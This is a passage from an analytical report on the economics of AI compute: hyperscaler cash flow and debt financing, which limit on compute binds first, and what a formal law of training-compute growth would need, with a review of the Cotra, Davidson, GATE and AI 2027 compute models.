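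In June 2026 Epoch AI found that capital spending at five of these companies had been growing by about 70% a year and operating cash flow by 23%. It extended both trends to estimate when each company's free cash flow would turn negative. *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026) reports that three of five technology giants had negative free cash flow in the third quarter.

| Company | Date on Epoch AI's trend | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 |
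|---|---|---|
| Amazon | mid-2026 | −$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet (Google) | early 2027 | −$9.1 billion |
| Meta | third quarter of 2027 | −$2.1 billion |
| Microsoft | third quarter of 2028 | +$18.6 billion |

Free cash flow at Alphabet and Meta turned negative earlier than the trend implied, although Alphabet's figure includes a $5.2 billion fine. S&P Global Ratings expects free cash flow at six large companies to recover only by 2029.

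A company can be profitable and still have negative free cash flow, because it pays for a data centre at once and earns the money back over years. In the meantime, it has to use savings, borrow or sell shares.

### Borrowing and selling shares

Investors have been willing to fund part of this spending. By June 2026 five large companies had raised $255 billion from bonds and new shares, more than twice as much as in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026). That was about a third of what they planned to spend on data centres by the end of the year. Alphabet alone raised $85 billion by selling shares (The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout from*).

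AI developers, which have much shorter financial records, can borrow with the help of their suppliers. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* (2026) describes how Anthropic did this. Lenders led by the investment firm Apollo committed $34.5 billion to a company created to buy Google's TPU chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments repay the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can recover money from the chips, and Broadcom, which supplies them, promises to cover most of any remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt. Lenders provided another $15.2 billion for five data centres, with similar support from Google.

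Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute. Anthropic announced a project when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, and the project still attracted nearly $50 billion in loans.

The largest part of the chip loan protected by Broadcom's promise, $24 billion, pays 5.75% interest, while the unprotected part pays 8.5%. At the higher rate, interest on that $24 billion would cost about $660 million more a year, which Anthropic could afford. But lenders accepted only $4.5 billion of unprotected debt, 13% of the loan, and without the promise they might not have lent the full amount at any reasonable rate. Borrowing this way therefore depends on how much risk Broadcom and Google are willing to take, and Google already has $924 billion of future purchase commitments.

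Shareholders have become more cautious. Alphabet's shares fell by more than 12% in a day after its October results, and Meta's fell by 7%. Phillips (2026) argues in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* that the AI boom now depends on investors continuing to fund it. Meta still had more than $82 billion in cash and securities, so it was not about to run out of money.

### Why fourfold growth would become so expensive

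Epoch AI argues that once OpenAI and Anthropic can no longer raise their share of the world's chips, fourfold annual growth in their computing would require total capital spending to more than double every year:

growth of capital spending = growth of computing bought ÷ growth of price-performance

Price-performance has been improving by 49% a year, so fourfold annual growth in computing would require spending to grow about 2.7-fold a year (4 ÷ 1.49). The table starts with spending of $1 trillion in 2027 and compares later spending with world output of about $120 trillion a year.

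| Growth in computing bought per year | Growth in capital spending per year | Spending in 2030 | Share of present world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | 1.7× | $4.7 trillion | 4% |
| 3× | 2.0× | $8.2 trillion | 7% |
| 4× | 2.7× | $19 trillion | 16% |
| 5× | 3.4× | $38 trillion | 31% |

Even the top row, which continues the recent rate, requires nearly five times as much spending in 2030 as in 2027. If spending levelled off, companies would keep adding chips and each dollar would buy better ones, so growth would continue, but much more slowly.

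### Could AI pay for it?

AI might raise economic output enough to justify these sums. Workers worldwide earn about $60 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI's 2024 study. In standard economic models, replacing most or all of their labour could make the economy grow at least ten times as fast.

In the fourfold case, companies would invest about $30 trillion from 2027 to 2030. To recover that over six years, the useful life that Google gives for its servers, they would need roughly $5 trillion a year in AI revenue, equal to 8% of the world's wages, plus enough to cover electricity and interest. OpenAI and Anthropic together had revenue of $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $108 billion at an annual rate. If they had to earn the whole $5 trillion themselves, their revenue would have to more than double every year until 2031. Both have recently grown faster than that, but from a much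 smaller base.

Timing is a bigger problem. Companies would have to spend most of the $30 trillion before the new data centres had earned much, so investors would have to believe in the growth before it arrived. They would probably want to see AI raising productivity across the economy first, but most executives in the survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite had seen no such effect. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has said the boom will end badly unless AI lifts GDP, according to Stanciuc.

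### A ranking by date

| Period | Most likely to bind first | Next | Main disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | Chips, especially memory | Sites with power | Money already binds |
| 2027–2028 | Chips | Power at a single site | Power or text binds first |
| 2030 and after | Money | Chip factories | AI-driven growth pays, and factories bind |

The best evidence for the present ranking is that TSMC could not meet demand even after allowing for its customers' finances and power supplies. Microsoft's unspent money also supports this ranking. However, Astra used only about 1% of the world's AI chips, so enough chips existed for a larger run. Chips limit training because companies also need them to run experiments and serve customers. If OpenAI received 10% more chips, its largest run might grow by much less than 10%.

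The Information, a technology news site, instead calls capital the primary bottleneck. It discussed financing with executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, which rent out chips and are much smaller than Microsoft. Money may well be the first limit for companies like these, while Microsoft waits for deliveries.

Chips will probably still be scarce in 2027 and 2028, because new orders can add little logic capacity before 2028 and SK Hynix has effectively sold out of memory until 2029. Power at a single site could limit the largest runs at about the same time. If Astra needed 270 MW and power use grows 3.6-fold a year, the largest run would need 2.7 GW by mid-2028, as much as Microsoft's entire Fairwater Wisconsin site. But a company could split the run between sites at little extra cost, so this report ranks power second, after chips.

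Epoch AI's 2024 study and CSIS both give more weight to power as a limit than the chip analyst Dylan Patel does. According to *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*, a summary of his views, he expects the United States to add power easily and logic and memory chips to be the limits by 2030. *Slowdown After 2028* projects that natural text will run out around 2027 to 2029. That would make extra compute less useful, but it would not prevent a company from using it.

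The argument that money would be the binding limit after 2030 rests mostly on arithmetic. On current trends, the largest training run four years from now would need about 16% of the world's chips, and further growth would then depend increasingly on total spending. Goldman Sachs's *Artificial Intelligence* gives a baseline of about $7.6 trillion for AI capital spending from 2026 to 2031. The bank's strategists also expect five American companies to spend $1.2 trillion in 2027, more than 50% above 2026 (الاقتصادية's *إنفاق عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي مرشح لتجاوز 1.2 تريليون دولار في 2027* (2026)). Together, these figures leave about $1.4 trillion a year for 2028 to 2031, so spending would hardly grow after 2027.

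If spending stayed flat, the amount of computing that companies buy each year would grow only about 1.5-fold annually, the rate at which price-performance improves. *Slowdown After 2028* projects that growth in training compute will become three to four times slower, which would reduce fivefold annual growth to a similar 1.5- to 1.7-fold. But forecasts of spending have often been too low. Wall Street's forecast for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026).

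If AI does earn enough to pay for much higher spending, chip factories could be the limit in 2030 instead. A new factory takes four to five years to plan and build, so chipmakers have to commit money in 2026 for production in 2030, and there could be a shortage if they commit too little.

Money could also bind much sooner if investors lost confidence. Chip rental prices would help show which limit had changed. They would fall if companies ran short of money and cancelled orders, and rise if the chip shortage worsened.

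## What must a formal law of compute growth contain?

A formal law would let someone use facts about chips, budgets and markets to calculate how fast training compute will grow, without relying on how fast it has grown in the past. No existing model does this. The best ones calculate part of the answer and assume the rest, usually how much companies will spend.

### What the law has to do

A straight line on a logarithmic chart fits training compute since 2020 fairly well, so a law has to do more than fit the data. It should derive the growth rate from things that researchers can measure separately, such as the price of chips and the income from a better model. Otherwise it gives no reason to expect the rate to last or to change.

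The same equations should also produce the breaks in the growth rate around 2010, 2018 and 2020. Fitting a new constant after each break would describe the breaks without explaining them.

Part of the growth in training compute comes from rising shares, such as the share of the world's chips that one company uses. A formula without ceilings on these shares will eventually predict that one company uses more chips than exist.

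Companies order chips and data centres months or years before they can use them, so the law must include delays. A law without delays would predict that a jump in revenue enlarges training runs at once, and a researcher who looked for the effect that early would wrongly conclude that revenue does not matter.

The law must also allow the binding constraint to change, because a law built on a single constraint would fail when another became binding. Packaging limited chip production in late 2024, memory did in 2026, and money may be the main limit by 2030.

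The law needs a term for training that is separate from experiments and serving users. Denain and Wu point out that companies also use chips to generate synthetic data and to train models they never release. OpenAI's stock of chips roughly quadrupled in 2025, yet GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5. A law that made training compute proportional to the stock of chips would have predicted an increase.

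The hardest requirement is to predict the effect of an intervention, such as a tax on chips or a new export control, because companies adapt. Suppose a company gives 10% of its chips to its largest run and then loses a fifth of all its chips. It can keep the run the same size by raising the share to 12.5%, which takes chips from experiments and users. A law has to predict how much of the loss the company would take out of training.

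### A small model

A simple formula for a leading company's largest run is

training compute = world stock × company's share × run's share × run length × speed

The company's share is the fraction of the world's stock of chips that it uses, and the run's share is the fraction of those chips that the company gives to the run. Speed is the rate at which an H100 computes, after allowing for utilisation.

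About 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025. If a company used 10% of them and put 10% of its share into one training run, that run would have 160,000 chips. In three months at 40% utilisation, these would perform about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as much as Grok 4's training run used.

The growth factors multiply too. The world stock tripled in 2025 while OpenAI's chips quadrupled, so OpenAI's share grew 1.33-fold. For training compute to grow fivefold, the product of the run's share of OpenAI's chips and its length must grow 5 ÷ 4 = 1.25-fold.

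| Stage | World stock | Company's share | Run's share and length | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything grows | 3× | 1.33× | 1.25× | 5× a year |
| The run's share and length stop growing | 3× | 1.33× | 1× | 4× a year |
| The company's share stops growing too | 3× | 1× | 1× | 3× a year |
| The stock grows only as fast as chip sales | 2.5× | 1× | 1× | 2.5× a year |

Over five years, fivefold growth multiplies training compute by 3,125, threefold growth by 243, and 2.5-fold growth by 98.

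The 1.25 is a remainder that nobody has measured. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimates that runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year. If that is right, the run's share of the company's chips must have fallen by about 11% a year.

The company's share also depends partly on how it is defined. Epoch AI leaves out the chips that Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for Microsoft's own customers. Counting them would raise OpenAI's total by about 25%, and its share of the world's computing from 11% to about 14%.

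### How quickly does the stock slow down?

The stages can come in a different order, and the last one has nearly begun, because the world stock grew only 2.6-fold in the past year. If the other factors stayed the same, training compute would now grow 2.6 × 1.33 × 1.25 = 4.3-fold a year.

The growth rate of the stock drifts towards that of chip sales. If the stock grows by a factor G in one year and chip sales grow by a factor g a year, then, ignoring chips that companies retire,

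growth of the stock next year = 1 + (G − 1) × g ÷ G

The chips added this year equal G − 1 times the old stock. Next year's additions are g times this year's, but by then the stock has grown by a factor of G.

Under the formula, a shock to sales would affect the stock slowly. If the stock and sales were both growing 2.5-fold a year and sales growth suddenly fell to 1.5-fold, the stock would still grow 1.9-fold in the first year, 1.7-fold in the second and 1.6-fold in the third.

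### How long could rising shares keep growth at fivefold?

Rising shares and longer runs can increase training compute only by a limited factor. In the example, the company has 10% of the world's chips and uses 10% of those for a three-month run. If it used every chip in the world for a full year, the run would be 10 × 10 × 4 = 400 times larger. A more realistic maximum might be 40% of the world's chips, with half of them in one run for nine months, which would make the run 4 × 5 × 3 = 60 times larger.

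The time until this reserve runs out is

years = ln(reserve) ÷ ln(5 ÷ growth of the world stock)

| Growth of the world stock per year | Growth needed from shares and run length | Years until a 60-fold reserve runs out | Years until a 400-fold reserve runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 1.67× | 8.0 | 11.7 |
| 2.5× | 2× | 5.9 | 8.6 |
| 2× | 2.5× | 4.5 | 6.5 |
| 1.5× | 3.3× | 3.4 | 5.0 |

Even the highest figure is under 12 years, so fivefold growth cannot continue indefinitely unless the world stock also grows fivefold. The actual times are probably shorter, because the company would have to take chips from its users and experiments long before it reached the maximum.

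In practice, a company's share would grow more slowly as it approached its ceiling, because the last chips are the hardest to win from other buyers. A common way to model this is to let the odds, s ÷ (1 − s), grow by a constant factor, where s is the share. If the share starts at 10% and first grows 1.33-fold a year, its odds rise 1.38-fold a year. It reaches 50% after about seven years, and by then it is growing only 1.16-fold a year. With a hard ceiling, the share would keep growing 1.33-fold a year until it stopped, and a forecaster would get no warning.

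### Adding an investment rule

So far the model is only an accounting breakdown with ceilings, because nothing in it decides how many chips a company buys. A simple investment rule is

S = b × R × x^τ

Here R is the company's yearly revenue when it places an order, x is the factor by which it expects revenue to grow each year, and τ (tau) is the delay in years until the chips arrive. The rule multiplies these to get the revenue the company expects on delivery. It then spends b dollars a year on chips for each dollar of that revenue. The number of chips it gets is

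new chips = the smaller of S ÷ price and the number on offer

The model now determines the company's share. Money limits the company when the first number is smaller, and chip production limits it when the second is smaller. Limits on power or buildings can enter the formula in the same way.

Suppose a company has $50 billion in revenue, expects it to triple every year, and spends a dollar on chips for each dollar of expected revenue. With a two-year delay, it orders $450 billion worth. If revenue only doubles each year, it reaches $200 billion, and the company has committed 2.25 times its revenue. With a six-month delay, the same mistake would commit it to only 1.22 times its revenue. Long delays therefore make a spending boom more likely to overshoot.

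A constant delay does not change the long-run growth rate. If every order arrives two years late, spending follows the same path two years later. Growth slows only if the delay keeps getting longer, as Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* expects. In the mildest version, companies go on placing orders at the old pace and only delivery slips. If each tenfold increase in scale adds d years to the delay, growth of r orders of magnitude a year falls to

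r ÷ (1 + d × r)

If a company's stock of compute would otherwise grow fourfold a year, it grows 2.4-fold when d is one year and 3.2-fold when d is four months. Growth slows further if investors also wait for each delivery before approving the next order.

Most of the numbers in the model are poorly known.

| Parameter | What outsiders know |
|---|---|
| Spending per dollar of expected revenue (b) | Anthropic spent $1.94 per dollar of current revenue in 2024 and $0.55 in early 2026 |
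| Expected growth of revenue (x) | OpenAI forecasts threefold growth in 2027 |
| Delay (τ) | From almost nothing for rented chips to five years for a new chip factory |
| Ceiling on the company's share | Unknown |
| Run's share of the company's chips | A few rough estimates, and no series over time |
| Run length | Usually two to four months, with a soft limit around nine |

The first row is the biggest problem for the rule, because a quantity the rule treats as constant varied by a factor of 3.5 in two years. Some of that variation may come from growth that Anthropic did not expect, since the rule uses expected revenue and the figures use actual revenue.

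Investors' expectations are hard to observe. In a working paper, Wachter infers expected productivity from AI investment by assuming that the last dollar invested just breaks even. Under this assumption, productivity would have to rise by a factor of about 2.7 in the near term. These expectations cannot also explain the investment, because the method calculates them from it. A law would need a separate measure of expectations, such as surveys of investors or companies' internal forecasts.

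### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, estimated when someone could afford to train an AI system capable of transforming the economy. Her model multiplies projected spending on the largest training run by the amount of computing a dollar buys. She set spending at $1 billion in 2025 and had it double about every two years until 2040. After that, spending grows more slowly until it reaches 1% of the largest economy's GDP, and then it grows in line with GDP. She based the 1% on the cost of the Manhattan and Apollo projects.

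*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar, 2023) compared Cotra's inputs with those of 31 or 32 superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. Cotra expected the price of computing to halve every 2.5 years, and her figures imply that training compute grows about 1.9-fold a year from 2025. The superforecasters expected spending to double every 8.4 years and prices to halve every 4.1 years, which implies growth of only 1.3-fold a year. Both rates are far below the actual trend.

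Cotra's starting level was too high, however. At her 2022 price estimate, a billion dollars buys 3.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP, almost eight times Grok 4's training compute. The superforecasters' median for the most expensive run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, which the Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar already judged too low in 2023. Many of the superforecasters had taken costs at the time and multiplied them by a modest factor.

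Spending growth affected the model's results more than any other input that Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar could compare. It is also the input the model explains least. Cotra caps spending and allows for the whole project to cost 2 to 10 times as much as the computing for the final run. But the model sets spending by date, so a chip shortage or a collapse in revenue would not change it.

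### Davidson's compute-centric model

Tom Davidson's model, which Open Philanthropy published in 2023, adds feedback loops. The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* describe how better AI automates more tasks, which raises its economic impact, attracts more investment and speeds up hardware progress. Davidson assumes that investors "wake up" and investment accelerates once AI can automate about 6% of cognitive work.

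The model uses effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Davidson's best guess is that AI able to do every cognitive task needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do a fifth of them. In the median simulation, this increase takes three years, or about 22-fold growth a year. Effective compute now grows about 15-fold a year if algorithms improve threefold a year, and 50-fold if they improve tenfold, so it is unclear whether the median simulation involves any acceleration.

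Spending in this model responds to AI's abilities, which is an improvement on a fixed spending path. But the level of ability at which spending accelerates is an assumption, and it produces a future break in the trend instead of explaining past ones.

### GATE

*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of AI and the economy, goes furthest in deriving investment. In the model, an imaginary planner chooses how much to spend on chips, research and everything else so that people can consume as much as possible over time. The planner also divides compute between training and running models.

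Fast growth is expensive in GATE because suppliers cannot expand smoothly. A simplified form of its equation gives the cost of new chips as a multiple of their normal price:

price multiple = ((1 + a × z)^χ − 1) ÷ (χ × a × z)

Here z is the rate at which the planner adds chips, relative to the existing stock. The constants a and χ (chi) set how steeply costs rise, and GATE uses values of χ above 2. Suppose a is 1 and χ is 3. Since GATE's chips lose 30% of their capacity a year, tripling the stock every year requires a z of about 1.4, and chips cost 3.1 times their normal price. Growing the stock fivefold a year raises the price to 4.1 times normal.

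This makes hurrying expensive but imposes no delay, so a planner with enough money can still get the chips immediately. Epoch AI notes that GATE does not explicitly include the time needed to build data centres and factories, and this helps explain why its recommended investment is so implausibly large.

GATE also treats the largest run as one that never ends, adding each year's training to the total, whereas companies usually start a new run from scratch. This simplification matters little when compute grows fivefold a year, because the most recent year supplies 80% of the total. It fails when growth slows, since at 1.5-fold growth the latest year supplies only a third. GATE's largest run would keep growing even if the world stopped adding chips.

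GATE does not model separate companies, so it includes neither their shares of the world's chips nor the rivalry between them. It measures research input in dollars, so experiments do not compete with training for the same chips. It also leaves out limits on data.

### The AI 2027 compute forecast

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) provided the hardware projections for AI 2027, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress. They are structured much like the small model. Dean expected the performance of chips of a given size to improve 1.35-fold a year and the quantity produced to grow 1.65-fold, so the world's stock of computing would grow about 2.25-fold a year. He expected the leading company's share to grow 1.5-fold a year, so its computing would grow about 3.4-fold (2.25 × 1.5).

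In 2025 the world stock tripled and OpenAI's share grew about 1.33-fold, so Dean underestimated the growth of the stock and overestimated that of the share. These errors partly offset each other, which brought his estimate of 3.4-fold growth closer to the actual fourfold growth than his estimate for the stock alone would suggest.

Dean projects that by the end of 2027 the leading company will use about 20% of its computing for training runs, 20% for synthetic data and 35% for experiments. In this projection, training takes a smaller share than before but uses at least 20 times as much computing as in 2024. That is growth of at least 2.7-fold a year over three years, which could be well below the 3.4-fold annual growth in the company's total computing.

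He also lets the limit on production change. Packaging and memory hold back production until 2027, and then a shortage of logic wafers cuts production growth from 1.65-fold to about 1.25-fold a year. But the growth rates and shares are his own judgements, informed by announced plans. If chip prices doubled, his formulas could not be used to calculate how much less companies would buy.

### Compute slowdowns and AI capability

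Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, start from a compute path and work out its effect on AI's abilities. They measure those abilities with the time horizon developed by the evaluation group METR, which is how long humans take to do the software tasks that an AI agent completes half the time.

They assume that algorithms improve through experiments, which need chips. Slower growth in compute then slows both training and algorithmic progress, and the growth rate of the time horizon falls in proportion. For future compute they use OpenAI's spending forecast to 2030, in which growth slows from about 2028. Under that forecast, AI agents reach a one-month time horizon in 2033 instead of 2029.

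Whitfill and colleagues take compute growth as given, so their result is not a law of compute growth. It could, however, supply the link from compute to capability that an investment rule needs, since revenue depends partly on capability. The result assumes that training compute and experiment compute grow at the same rate. If training compute grew fivefold a year and experiment compute fourfold, with a tenth of research compute going to training, their formula would understate the growth of the time horizon by about 6%. An error of that size hardly matters for forecasting capability, but a law of training compute has to distinguish fivefold growth from fourfold.

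| Model | Takes as given | Calculates | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Spending and chip prices over time | Size of the largest run | Past breaks, delays, interventions |
| Davidson | When investors wake up | Effective compute and automation | Past breaks |
| GATE | How much compute automation needs, how costs rise with speed | Investment, training and the economy | Separate companies, building times |
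| Dean | Chip production and companies' shares | Each company's computing and its uses | Causes of spending, interventions |
| Whitfill and colleagues | A company's spending plan | AI capability | Causes of compute growth |

Dean's forecast includes individual companies and supply limits, and GATE includes a planner that chooses how much to invest. A model that kept Dean's companies and supply limits but let each company choose its own investment, as GATE's planner does, would meet more of the requirements than either. Hao and Merrill's theory of the most profitable training run could be used to model each company's choice, if someone measured how much customers value better models. None of these models reproduces the breaks of 2018 and 2020.

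### Can there be a law when so few companies decide?

The argument against a law is that a few people set the trend. According to Epoch AI, five companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The record for the largest training run depends on even fewer companies, and would have grown more slowly up to early 2025 without xAI.

Statistical laws usually work because individual differences cancel out. If 500 companies each set budgets that differ randomly from some norm, typically by a factor of two, their average will typically be within about 3% of that norm. With five companies, the typical error is about 36%. The economist Xavier Gabaix found in 2011 that events at the 100 largest American firms explained about a third of the fluctuations in the country's growth, and AI is far more concentrated than the American economy.

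Companies can also change how they decide how much to spend. A rule fitted to years when investors rewarded spending may fail once investors begin to punish it, as they did with Alphabet and Meta in October 2026.

Even a few companies can produce a regular trend if they face the same limits. They buy from the same chipmakers, pay similar prices and raise money from many of the same investors. When one pulls back, another can take over its chips, as Anthropic did when it rented Colossus 1 from xAI. Moore's law held for decades in an industry led by a few manufacturers.

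A new record also requires only one company to attempt it. Suppose that in a given year each company has an even chance of attempting the largest run it can. The chance that nobody does is 50% with one company, 25% with two, and about 3% with five. This assumes that the companies decide independently, but a financial crisis or a cheaper method of improving models could lead all five to hold back together. Something like that happened after late 2024, when new reinforcement learning methods made smaller runs attractive to several companies at once.

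The world's stock of AI chips is therefore a better candidate for a law than the largest training run. Factories take years to build, so analysts can predict much of the chip supply for the next two years, and no company can change it quickly. A law for the stock would only set an upper limit on the largest run. The largest run is currently far below that limit, since GPT-6 Astra used only about 1% of the world's chips.

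Counting all large models also reduces dependence on one company's choice, although missing disclosures distort the count. Epoch AI projected more than 200 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030.

### Tests that would separate the candidate laws

The simplest test is to wait. The table starts from Grok 4 in July 2025 and applies five growth rates for three years.

| Candidate | Growth per year | Largest run in July 2028 |
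|---|---|---|
| The trend continues whatever happens to chips | 5× | 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| World stock, with shares and run length still growing | 4.3× | 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| World stock alone | 2.5× | 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Cotra's spending and price paths | 1.9× | 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| The superforecasters' spending and price paths | 1.3× | 1 × 10²⁷ FLOP |

Even good estimates of training compute can be wrong by a factor of three. The first two candidates' predictions would take more than seven years to differ by that much, so we cannot soon tell them apart by the size of the largest run. By contrast, the predictions from the trend and from the growth of the stock alone differ eightfold by 2028.

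If Astra used 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is a rough estimate, the record has grown about 1.7-fold a year since Grok 4, which is closest to Cotra's rate. If Astra's run lasted twice as long as that estimate assumes, the record has grown about threefold a year, a little faster than the world stock. This early evidence is too weak to show which rate is right, because it comes from one model whose run length is a guess.

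Tests based on causes could give results sooner. Run length may reach its soft limit around 2027. If the growth of training compute then falls by a factor of about 1.4, companies were letting the other factors determine how fast compute grows. If it stays at fivefold because companies build larger clusters or combine more sites, they are aiming for a compute target and adjusting their hardware to reach it.

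Nvidia's Rubin chips should provide a test of how computing prices affect spending on training. If the chips make computing much cheaper, the theory that companies choose the most profitable run predicts that they will spend more on training than they otherwise would have. If companies instead have a fixed budget, they will spend the same, and if they have a fixed compute target, they will spend less. Analysts would have to compare companies that get Rubin chips early with those that get them late, because demand is changing for everyone at the same time.

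Surprises in revenue would be the best evidence for the investment rule. A company that earns more than it forecast should order more chips soon afterwards and install them after the usual delay. Anthropic is now a good subject because it publishes its accounts. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The quarter's spending was about $0.59 per dollar of revenue, close to the ratio in the first half of the year. If the ratio rises above 1 as Anthropic's commitments fall due, the simple rule can hold only if the company had expected much higher revenue.

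Testing the share of the world's chips that each company uses will take longer, because Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) describes many of its figures as substantially uncertain. The 90% interval for OpenAI at the end of 2025 spans a factor of 1.75, more than the 1.33-fold growth the small model assumes per year. But OpenAI's plans fit the model. The company expects "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 GW, its power capacity will grow 2.5-fold a year from 2025, and its computing power about 3.5-fold a year as chips become more efficient. With the world stock growing 2.6-fold a year, OpenAI's share would grow 1.35-fold a year.

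A sudden loss of chips would show most directly how companies protect their training runs. If a company lost 20% of its supply and its next large run shrank by 20%, the run's share would be roughly fixed. If the run stayed the same size, the company would have cut the computing available for experiments or users instead. To tell which, researchers would need to know how the company divides its computing. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish figures that would help, including the training compute of models since 2024 and the computing spent on experiments. They found no public data on how much computing companies use to run AI models that do research.
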